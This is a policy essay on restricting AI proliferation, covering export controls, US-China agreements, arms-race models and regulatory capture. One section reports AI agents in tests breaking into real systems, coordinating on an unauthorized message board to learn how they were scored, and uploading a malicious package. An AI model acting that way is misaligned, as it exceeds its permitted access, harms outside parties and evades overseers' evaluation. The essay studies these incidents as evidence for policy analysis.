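A high *v* thus makes renunciation irrational but leaves denial attractive. *v* doesn't directly affect the choice between guarding the technology and leaving it unguarded, since the leader gets that benefit either way. But it can raise the cost of enforcement, because the more useful a technology is, the more its makers lose when a government blocks exports. If lost sales came to 500 in the example, the total cost of denial would be 700, and the leader would do better to leave the technology unguarded.

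Nobody knows the value of *q*, even for the germ weapons that Nixon gave up. If a capability would spread just as fast whatever the leader did, *q* would be zero and the leader would no longer have this reason to renounce it. The model also leaves out any rival that keeps the capability after the leader gives it up. Such a rival would increase the leader's losses from renouncing it.

A company earns revenue from a model, but most of the damage from a terrorist attack would fall on other people, so its *L* is smaller than the government's unless courts or customers make it pay for that damage. A leading state may therefore want a restriction that its leading companies do not want.

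A leader might also renounce one narrow AI ability, such as designing pathogens, and keep everything else. That ability is worth little by itself, so the reasoning about low-value weapons applies to it. But it is hard to separate cleanly from the others. Choussat notes that the skills that make a model useful are often the ones that help with weapons, and a company could give a model skill in dangerous biology by training it for medical research.

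### A program of denial

Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the premise that every country has an interest in limiting what terrorists can do with AI. Their three-part nonproliferation program borrows from existing controls on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons.

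- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced chips are and keeping them away from hostile buyers, much as governments account for enriched uranium. Officials would license exports and check that chips stay where the buyer said they would. Manufacturers could add features that confirm a chip's location or disable it if someone moves it.
- *Information security* means protecting model weights and research secrets. A thief who copies the weights has the whole model, and nobody can get it back. Companies would therefore screen employees, limit who can reach the weights and accept help from intelligence agencies.
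- *AI security* means building safeguards into the models and the services that offer them. Developers would train models to refuse dangerous requests and would check who a customer is before allowing sensitive work in biology. They would also work on keeping the systems themselves under control.

A group that wants a dangerous model can build one, steal one or use somebody else's, and the program makes all three harder. It does nothing about a company that publishes powerful weights, which the group could then download instead of stealing.

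For rival superpowers, which can build their own models, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang rely on deterrence instead. They argue that no state can safely try to gain sole control of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. Its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, by hacking it or, if necessary, attacking its data centers. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep deterrence stable, governments would build data centers far from cities, let rivals see some of what goes on inside, and spell out in advance how they would escalate.

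Sabotage is a less reliable deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A country knows when a nuclear weapon has hit it, but if it is watching a rival's data centers, it has to judge whether the next model will be decisive. It could start a war by guessing wrong or lose its chance to act by waiting. Still, the paper is right that some deterrent of this kind is needed, because controls aimed at terrorists don't restrain the governments that run them.

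### The interest that the United States and China share

Choussat goes further in a sequel on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. He expects the price of training a model of any given ability to keep falling, so withholding chips and secrets only delays others. The biggest developers will probably reach a dangerous capability first, which gives governments time to act before others can afford it. Making that lead permanent would take active enforcement against anyone who tried to catch up.

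He rules out the United States giving up superintelligence on its own, as the model above would predict for anything so valuable. He thinks both powers might accept a coalition in which the United States and China control the supply of AI hardware and stop everyone else from building superintelligence. Neither wants terrorists to have weapons of mass destruction, and both would lose influence if many countries had systems as strong as theirs.

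A commenter also hoped for such a pact but said it was unlikely for now. Choussat gave two reasons for optimism. First, the United States and the Soviet Union jointly restricted nuclear and biological weapons even though they were further apart than the United States and China are today. Second, after the Chinese government violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests in 1989, the White House stayed in secret contact with Beijing despite public anger. He was least confident that officials would act fast enough, because they might not understand what was happening in time or might listen to Nvidia's lobbyists.

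The history is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, which shows the risk of unverified agreements. The superpowers did work together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, but the parties to an AI pact would have to watch far more potential developers.

The commenter also raised the danger of concentrated power, while allowing that it might be the lesser evil. Choussat accepted the concentration. He replied that a state cannot enforce rules on people who have weapons as strong as its own, so adding competing projects would not make anyone safer. He would keep the number small, with one American project, one Chinese and perhaps a few for other large blocs. He would also divide authority inside each, as with nuclear weapons, where enough people have to cooperate that no single official can easily use them for blackmail. This is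 a reasonable defense against a coup by a few insiders but a poor one against a government whose officials agree with each other. People in countries without a project would also have no one in the chain of command.

Specialists in an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked out a more modest version. Chan, in *AI risks from non-state actors*, argues that the United States and China could agree on common safeguards for cyber, chemical and biological requests, share information about people who try to misuse models, and open an emergency line. Common safeguards matter because an attacker refused by one country's models can try the other's, which he calls "safety arbitrage." An emergency line would help if a group attacked one country and made the other look responsible.

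The Chinese contributors agree that the interest is real but define it more narrowly. Zheng Lefeng writes that cooperation is possible because it would not require either country to hold back its own AI development. He wants to prevent the most catastrophic uses but warns against "comprehensive technology denial regimes." Qi Haotian fears that broad restrictions would widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and asks for help with regulation and enforcement in the developing world. Hendrycks and his co-authors would restrict terrorists' access partly through controls on chips, and the existing American controls treat China as one of the main parties to exclude. A Chinese official could want to disarm terrorists as much as an American does and still refuse to support such controls.

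American officials see no conflict between preventing the misuse of AI and staying ahead of China. In May 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent promised a protocol with China to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, and in the same interview said it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to stay ahead of China, according to *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026).

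The models that the two governments let their companies release are better evidence of how strongly they feel the shared interest. The best open-weight model is Chinese, and anyone can download it, including terrorists. Washington also permits open releases, and Beijing may judge that such models are not yet dangerous enough to restrict. But a government that feared misuse above all else would probably start by restricting the weights its own companies give away.

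### A nuclear-style treaty for chips

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) contains the most detailed plan for turning these interests into law. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, members may not export nuclear material to countries that fail to meet the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would apply the same rule to the most advanced AI chips. A new International AI Agency would set standards for safe and secure development, and members would sell large quantities of chips only to countries that met those standards. A country that fell short could regain access by complying, an option that current American export controls do not offer.

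He would build up to this in stages. Chipmakers and their largest customers would first report every transfer to a registry, and he thinks reports from six companies would be enough to start. A chain of custody would come next, making the last recorded holder responsible for a missing chip, with random audits to catch cheats. Manufacturers would then add security features to the chips. Members would refuse chips to countries outside the agreement only in the final stage.

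Belfield thinks chips may be easier to control than nuclear supplies. Each type of equipment on the international list of sensitive nuclear goods has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three, nearly all in the United States or allied countries. Hoarding chips does not help a country for long, because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. Governments that regulate their own AI companies would have another reason to join chip controls, because they would not want business to move to a "compute haven" with no rules.

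In the same collection as Chan's essay, Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings takes nearly the opposite view from Belfield. He expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology because computers lack a large, distinctive footprint. But Belfield is describing the training of frontier models, which is hard to hide, while O'Hanlon's point holds for running a finished model on a few ordinary machines. A chip treaty could slow the arrival of new dangerous models in more countries, but it could not recover one that had already leaked.

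Belfield concedes several other weaknesses. Controls encourage smuggling, domestic chip industries and training methods that need fewer chips. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a system that allows some countries a capability and denies it to others, which is an old complaint about the nuclear treaty. He expects the agency to begin without China. The scheme also depends on frontier AI continuing to need ever more computing power in one place. He says the case for the scheme would be much weaker if better algorithms or distributing training across many sites changed that.

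Its great advantage over plain denial is that members would have to regulate themselves. Their companies would give notice of large training runs, assess the risks and submit models for independent testing. Enforcing these rules against the United States would be awkward. In principle, Taiwan could withhold advanced chips, most of which it makes, and the Netherlands could withhold machines that chip factories need, but both depend on the United States for their defense.

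### Whose losses the leader counts

Even if leaders want scarcity and achieve it, everyone else becomes safer only to the extent that their losses overlap with the leader's. In the model, *L* is the loss to the leader alone. For a pandemic the overlap is nearly complete, because a germ released anywhere can reach Washington or Beijing within days. An attack that shuts down hospitals in one small country might barely harm the leader, so the leader would spend too little on preventing it. In other cases the leader would restrict too much. If a developing country used a good model to build its own software industry, the leader would lose customers while the world as a whole gained.

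The argument from self-interest therefore covers misuse by others fairly well, especially misuse that crosses borders, but it covers loss of control only in part. Fewer projects mean fewer chances for a system to escape its makers, and a leader has good reason to fear a careless project abroad. The model leaves out the danger from the leader's own project, however, because it includes only the technology's value when it works. Suppose the leader believed there was a 1 percent chance that its system would cause a disaster with losses of 1,000,000. The expected loss would be 10,000, more than the 9,400 that the technology brings in under denial, so the leader should renounce it instead. A leader who put the chance at 0.1 percent would carry on, so the choice depends on what the leader believes about its own engineering.

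Scarcity could help indirectly by giving the leader time. A developer that is two years ahead can stop for six months to test its systems and still be ahead, while one that is two weeks ahead may feel that it can't stop. This is probably the best reason to think that denial reduces the risk from the leader's own AI, but it works only if the leader uses the time for safety. The equalizer argument gives the leader no motive to do so, and a leader that wants to stay ahead of its rivals has some motive to use the time to extend its lead.

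The argument is weakest on abuse of power by the leader, because some of what the leader counts as a loss makes others safer. Bessent said the United States would use its lead to set the course with "US best practices, US values" and then "roll those out to the world," according to AFP's *Bessent to CNBC* (2026). Countries that share those values may be content with this, but they would have little say if the values changed. Thompson counts North Korea's bomb as a loss because it stops the United States from attacking. Most countries have good reason to wish North Korea had no bomb, but a government that feared an American attack would want the same protection for itself.

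## The view that rivalry and profit outweigh restraint

A leader that would be safer if AI stayed scarce may still help spread it, because it fears losing its lead and, if it is a company, sales. Neither fear mattered much when the United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, because they were of little use to the armed forces and brought companies little profit. AI helps with almost everything that governments and companies do, so skeptics expect leaders to build it as fast as they can and restrict it only where they would give up little by doing so.

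A state's restraint works only if its rivals join in. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a government that slows its own AI development may fall behind, however well it regulates its companies. He concludes that almost any lasting restraint would need international verification. This is an obstacle to his own proposal, a halt to frontier development.

### Companies that sell AI and companies that give it away

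Training a frontier model is expensive, and a developer recovers the money by selling to as many customers as its computers can serve. It can keep some control by hosting the model. A chipmaker cannot keep such control after delivering a chip, because the buyer can train whatever it likes. China was one of Nvidia's largest markets before the US government restricted sales there.

A company that trails the leaders may do better by charging nothing for its models. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, explained in a 2024 essay that Meta could publish its Llama models because it did not make its money selling access to AI. Releasing the weights for free cost Meta few sales and could draw customers away from competitors that charged. A company can also give a model away to sell something used with it. Amazon, which released the weights of Ergo in December 2026, rents out the kind of computers needed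 to run it.

Chinese developers have further reasons to publish their models' weights. Foreign companies hesitate to send their data to servers in China, but they can run a downloaded Chinese model on their own machines. Export controls have left Chinese developers short of chips, and users who download a model supply their own. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed would not hold off competitors for long, and that publishing earned his company respect and helped it attract talent. The Chinese government encourages open releases and presents them abroad as a contrast with American controls.

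Most of these reasons weaken as a company catches up. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models, but in September 2025 it kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026 and now answer to investors who want revenue. Chinese developers are holding back some models but still publish others, including the best open-weight model in December 2026. A Chinese company that took the lead would have the same reasons as OpenAI and Anthropic to keep its weights private.

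For now, the runner-up's interest in publishing capable models partly undoes the leader's restrictions, because safeguards on an American model protect people only until another company publishes a model with the same capabilities.

### American chip controls since 2022

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead in chips was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible." Three weeks later, the Commerce Department began requiring licenses to sell China the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It gave a narrower official reason, saying that China used such chips to develop weapons, plan military operations and abuse human rights.

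The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both computing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers versions with slower connections. Commerce dropped the connection threshold in October 2023 to close that gap, and Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20. It has much less computing power but plenty of fast memory, which suits it to running trained models.

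A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have capped chip sales to most of the world. It wanted to stop chips from reaching China through other countries and to keep frontier development in the United States and among close allies. The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May, saying it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

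The new administration's policy on direct sales to China changed even faster. In April 2025 it required a license for Nvidia's H20 chips because they might end up in Chinese supercomputers, and Nvidia warned investors of a loss of up to $5.5 billion. In July it agreed to let sales resume. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the United States wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted to the American technology stack," and he tied the decision to a deal on rare earths, metals used in many electronic products. In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from such sales.

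In December 2025 Trump went further and approved sales of a stronger chip, the H200, to selected Chinese customers, with 25 percent of the income going to the government. Eight months earlier, the government had restricted the H20 as a danger. Trump said the H200 sales would protect national security, create American jobs and keep America's lead in AI.

The United States and China also bargained with their restrictions. In September 2025 the United States extended its export blacklist to companies owned by blacklisted firms, and China tightened its controls on rare earths. The two presidents settled the dispute in South Korea that fall. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to effectively drop those controls and to stop retaliating against American chip companies. The United States suspended the blacklist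 extension for a year.

The November 2026 rule on rented chips moved policy back toward denial. It was meant to keep sensitive American technology from China and other countries under arms embargoes, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The license requirement for five more countries is meant to stop Chinese customers from using data centers there remotely, according to a *Wall Street Journal* passage quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). The rule took effect on November 19, and data-center operators have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut off access.

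The timing suggests that embarrassment played a part. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned the week before in a scandal involving an employee of Megaspeed, a data-center company. Federal investigators had been examining since 2024 whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. The *Journal* called the rule the latest sign of the affair's influence on policy. House Democrats have since asked for records of the investigation, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

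Profit clearly shaped these decisions, but it did not always decide them. When Trump approved the H200 for China, he kept Nvidia's newest chips, the Blackwell line, off limits. The November rule was also expensive for American business. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of work by the chip-research firm of that name, says the rule delayed or canceled $12.58 billion in cloud business. The firm also estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power, more than a large nuclear reactor produces, have reached China anyway. The government has wanted to deny China chips since 2022, but how much it would give up to do so has varied with trade talks and scandals.

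### Why rivals have trouble checking each other

Two rivals that both wanted to slow down would still have to prove to each other that they had done so. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that governments refuse to let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors who can prove that a base holds no banned weapons can also learn how to attack it. Such inspections could remove the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals rarely sign arms treaties, even though both should benefit from keeping the same balance of power for less money.

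In their model, one state might arm in secret while another monitors it. An attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. If it fails, the monitor still detects it with probability *τ*. Let *G* be what the cheat would gain from success, and *S* the total that both sides save by having a deal, which is also the most that the monitor could offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out the discount on future gains, the state will keep its word if

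(*λ* + *τ* × (1 − *λ*)) × *S* ≥ *λ* × *G* − *k*

The left side is the chance that cheating is discovered, multiplied by the reward the cheater would lose. Successful cheating is always discovered, because a newly armed state wants to use its power to bargain. The right side is the expected gain from cheating.

A state has to watch its rival more closely if that rival could arm faster. As an invented example, suppose *S* is 20, *G* is 100 and *k* is 1. If an attempt to arm has a 10 percent chance of success, the monitor must be able to detect at least 39 percent of failed attempts. If the chance of success is 20 percent, other things equal, the minimum rises to 94 percent.

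Monitoring also has an upper limit, beyond which the monitor learns so much that it would do better to attack, or to build up its own forces, than to keep the deal. If that limit lies below the level needed to deter cheating, no treaty will satisfy both sides.

Their most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programs for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. American officials took this as a sign of guilt. Saddam Hussein had another reason for secrecy, because a thorough inspection would have revealed how to kill him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programs also guarded him, the United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams.

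Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. Battleships took years to build, usually in plain view, so spies could count them. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, so limits on air forces would have needed inspections. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how small its military stocks had become.

AI resembles aircraft in this respect, because the same data center can serve a drug company or an army. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell the difference might learn a developer's training methods or see military secrets. Barnett adds that a government that has trained a dangerous model may be unable to prove it has deleted every copy. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive.

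The theory explains the Biological Weapons Convention less well, because that treaty has no inspections. The United States could accept the risk of Soviet cheating because it did not depend on germ weapons, but few American officials would as readily accept the risk of a secret Chinese superintelligence. Some Cold War treaties also depended on both sides accepting that they were roughly equal and could destroy each other. An essay in War on the Rocks warns that a race for a lasting monopoly on AI may give rivals no similar reason for restraint.

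### How a race affects caution

Without a treaty, each side can still choose how carefully to proceed. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states competing to be first to use a technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and some chance of moving up a level in each period. It then decides whether to deploy the technology or wait.

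A state at level 2 can deploy the strongest version it knows how to build or a weaker one that it understands better. The strongest version offers the best chance of winning but also carries the highest risk of a disaster. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can no longer cause a disaster. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster. Here *e* is enmity, or how much each state would hate to lose. It lies between 0 and 1, so both would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

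A simplified example with invented numbers shows why a state that is behind can be more dangerous than one that has caught up. In it, deploying the weaker version ends the race 20 percent of the time, in either victory or disaster. The risk of disaster is 1 percent for a state at level 2 but 11 percent for a state at level 1, which is already working at the edge of its knowledge. Enmity is 0.9, and the other state waits.

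- *Tied at level 2.* If both wait, each wins half the time, for an expected payoff of −0.45. One attempt with the weaker version gives −0.01 + 0.8 × (−0.45) = −0.37, which is better, so the state deploys it and accepts a 1 percent risk of disaster.
- *Behind, at level 1 against level 2.* If both wait, the laggard wins only a quarter of the time, because it has to draw level and then win an even race. Its expected payoff is −0.675. One attempt gives −0.11 + 0.8 × (−0.675) = −0.65, so it gambles on an 11 percent risk.

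If enmity falls to 0.5, the laggard's payoff is −0.375 for waiting and −0.41 for deploying, so it waits.

The full model has the same pattern. A gap between the two states is more dangerous than a tie when enmity is high and the laggard's technology is good enough to give it a real chance. If either condition fails, the laggard holds off, and catching up would increase the danger. A laggard that is hopelessly behind gives up, which is often the safest situation. The leader's advantage lets it wait, but if it expects the laggard to gamble, it may deploy early to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

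Safety research can make disaster more likely in this model. In one example with low enmity, both states use their strongest versions at every stage once the risk of doing so falls below about 17 percent. When the risk is just above that figure, the laggard holds off, and the overall chance of disaster is lower.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, had reached a simpler answer. Each team in their model chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will work without disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. If the teams know each other's capabilities and the best is ahead by *Δ*, it chooses

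*s* = *Δ* / *e*

To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it can expect *s* × (1 − *e*). The two payoffs are equal when *Δ* = *s* × *e*, so at that level of safety the second team has no reason to reduce its safety further. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's AI has an even chance of disaster, while doubling the lead makes that AI completely safe.

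A larger lead never makes the leader less careful in this model, because the most capable team always wins and a laggard never deploys what it has. That assumption suits a race to a distant goal. Chinese companies are only months behind and can deploy capable models now, so they are closer to the laggard in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Chip controls might make the race safer if they left China far behind, but more dangerous if they kept it close behind and convinced its leaders that America meant to dominate them. Both models treat enmity as fixed, so neither covers the resentment that a restriction can cause.

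Uncertainty about the size of the lead adds to the danger. *Information Hazards in AI Races* points out that a state may put too much into capability and too little into safety if it overestimates its rival. States can easily make this mistake because companies keep their strongest models private.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

After the talks on AI guardrails that Bessent described in May, Xi visited Washington in late September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. The summit produced no major breakthrough, but analysts thought its new working groups could keep disputes from escalating. Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that AI must develop under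 human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, the day the new chip rule took effect. Xi urged the two countries to work together on AI's security risks, and Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The meeting was friendly but left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

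The next day Bessent said both presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is broader than a similar statement by Biden and Xi in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But "involved" is a weak requirement, because an officer who approves a hundred targets a minute on a computer's advice would still meet it.

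The incident channel and the statement on military decisions do not limit which models either country may build or release. They also require no inspections, which may be why the two governments could agree on them. Each side chooses what to reveal through the channel.

Xi's support for cooperation is not strong evidence that China would accept real limits. A country that is behind in AI benefits from rules that slow the country ahead, and Xi could call for safety talks without giving anything up when he expected Trump to reject global regulation. Trump's refusal is easier to interpret because the United States would have given up more under binding rules.

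### Whether a lead has made companies careful

OpenAI and Anthropic were among the leading AI developers in 2026, but having a lead did not reliably make a developer careful. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to find out how OpenAI was scoring the test. In June, another OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

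Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted signs that the targets were real. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior reckless but found no attempt to hide it.

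Both companies could have prevented the basic failures without a long pause. Checking that a test computer is offline takes far less time than the three months by which the best American model led the best Chinese one. These incidents are therefore evidence that a lead doesn't automatically make companies careful, at least when it is this short.

*Racing to the Precipice* describes a model in which the leader's caution depends on its distance from the second team, whatever country that team is in. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's nearest competitors. Denying chips to China can lengthen the American lead without widening either company's lead over the other, because both can still buy the chips. A government that wanted its companies to use a national lead for safety would also have to restrain the race between them.

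The incidents are still imperfect evidence of carelessness. All the Anthropic cases and the Hugging Face attack happened in tests of dangerous abilities, which a less responsible company might not run. *The AI arms race is putting safety last*, a commentary in Pearls and Irritations, treats one such break-in as a warning but concedes that the developers had weakened the models' safeguards for the test and that the models did no serious harm. Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests, so the problem was not limited to the two leaders. Companies that disclosed nothing may have had fewer incidents, or may not have looked for them.

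Anthropic did restrict itself in October. After finding that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites, it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. That makes its tests less realistic and presumably slows some of its work. Anthropic acted only after a series of incidents, but it did so with competitors close behind.

### Limits that rivals could still accept

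The theories that explain why rivals race also describe some agreements they could make. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster, so both would benefit from removing the most dangerous options. Armstrong and colleagues likewise think teams could agree to take more precautions than competition alone would allow. Any such agreement would have to overcome the problem of inspections.

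In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles of intermediate range. American negotiators had first proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, then realized that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. They settled on a narrower scheme, in which inspectors would monitor one missile plant with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the designs of other missiles. Coe and Vaynman note that the Soviet Union could have hidden some violations under this scheme, but the risk was low enough for both sides to accept.

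A comparable device for AI would report only whether a data center was training a model above an agreed size. Barnett describes a system of this kind, in which governments gather large clusters of chips into monitored sites. He thinks most of the world's AI computing power is already in relatively few large data centers, which would help. If neither side trusted the monitors, both could disconnect their chips and let rival inspectors confirm that the chips were off, but they would then lose every other use of them.

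An agreed limit on the computing power used for training would work only for a time, because it would have to keep falling as methods improve. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Governments may also refuse to admit inspectors to military data centers. Better sensors would not necessarily solve that problem. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that technology that makes a treaty easier to check can also make spying easier.

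Agreements about uses that neither side values would need much less checking. In the earlier example, with a 10 percent chance of success, the state would keep its word without any monitoring if the gain from cheating fell from 100 to 20. A joint ban on using AI to design mirror bacteria might be one such agreement, since neither the United States nor China could release the bacteria without endangering its own people.

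## The view that restrictions entrench those who impose them

A restriction that lasts despite rivalry and the profit motive can still benefit the leader more than it improves anyone's safety. Critics of concentrated power worry that such restrictions could entrench a company against its competitors, a ruler against his own citizens, or a state against other states.

### How a safety rule can hurt competitors

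A company can try to drive out a competitor by cutting its own prices, but it loses money in the meantime. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes a cheaper method, which is to raise the competitor's costs. A rival with higher costs soon sells less, so the larger company gains at once, without having to outlast it. Government rules are one way to do this. A compulsory product standard, for instance, may shut out rivals while costing the dominant company almost nothing.

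In their model, one dominant company competes with many small ones. The dominant company gains from a cost increase, even one it has to pay itself, if the price at which it can sell its usual output rises by more than its average cost.

Suppose that a safety rule costs every AI developer $20 million a year and that a subscription costs $200 a year (these numbers are invented). A developer with 100 million subscribers pays 20 cents per subscriber, or 0.1 percent of its revenue. One with a million subscribers pays $20 per subscriber, or 10 percent. If some small developers then close and the price of a subscription rises by $1, a large developer that keeps all its subscribers collects another $100 million a year, which leaves it $80 million ahead after compliance costs.

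This strategy can work even among companies of equal size. Hviid and Olczak (2015) show in *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs* that a company can profit from a higher fixed cost, even when it pays that cost in full, provided the cost drives a competitor out. In a standard model where companies choose how much to produce, three identical companies might each earn 9 before fixed costs of 6, leaving a profit of 3. With only two companies, each would earn 16 before fixed costs, because fewer sellers share the market and they compete less fiercely. A rule that raises fixed costs to 9 leaves all three with no profit, so one closes. The other two then make 16 − 9 = 7 each, more than double their old profit, while customers pay more.

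The company that lobbies for such a rule has to be sure that it won't be the one to close. Hviid and Olczak argue that lobbying signals that the company will stay, since no company would pay to raise costs in a market it planned to leave. Their model fits frontier AI better than a market with thousands of sellers, because losing one frontier developer would leave very few others.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

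Economists have long noticed that companies sometimes ask for regulation. In the 1970s, Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules for a White House council and was surprised that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive ones. In 1983, as executive director of the Federal Trade Commission, he explained why in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because they sold illegal liquor when the bars were shut.

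Yandle later concluded, as quoted by the Cato Institute, that "durable social regulation" appears when both kinds of group demand it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has applied the theory to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists. Large AI companies would then be the bootleggers.

The theory explains who supports a rule, but it doesn't show whether the rule is good. Alcohol did harm people, even though bootleggers profited from the ban. But the bootlegger's support does affect the form of the law, because he wants the bars to close and the drinking to continue. An AI company in his position would want rules that kept competitors away from the frontier but didn't restrict its own work there.

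### What research on capture in AI has found

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules that govern it to its own benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons why AI is prone to it: the technology changes fast, companies know far more about it than officials do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. Legislators who realize how little they know ask for expert help, and the dominant companies are the ones who can give it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that none of this has to involve corruption, and that large technology companies have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new ones. It also predicts that other groups, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, will try to use an AI regulator to protect their jobs.

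Most of the evidence concerns companies that want less regulation. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* draws on interviews with 17 experts, who mainly worried that industry influence would lead to no rules, weak rules or rules that favored some goals too heavily over others. Agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems officials think about at all, came up in 15 of the interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. For *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, the AI Accountability Lab searched 100 articles about the EU's AI Act and three global AI summits and found 249 cases that fit one of 27 known patterns of capture. This count shows that companies try to influence policy in many ways, but not how often they succeed, and articles about four big political events probably contain more lobbying than usual.

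Critics usually accuse AI companies of lobbying for weak rules, but Anthropic has faced nearly the opposite complaint, that it supports strict rules to entrench its own position. A company could want both, with weak rules for itself and strict ones for its competitors.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar," accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing" (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*).

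Anthropic's chief executive answered a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He said that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had supported a California law, SB 53, because Congress was too slow. He said that the law exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He also thought it made no sense to accuse Anthropic of wanting to hurt startups, since they were among its most important customers.

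The text of the law, State of California's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), mostly supports him. It has two thresholds:

- A *frontier developer* has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It may not mislead anyone about catastrophic risks.
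- A *large frontier developer* also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, counting its affiliates. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and tell the state regularly about risks from models that it uses internally.

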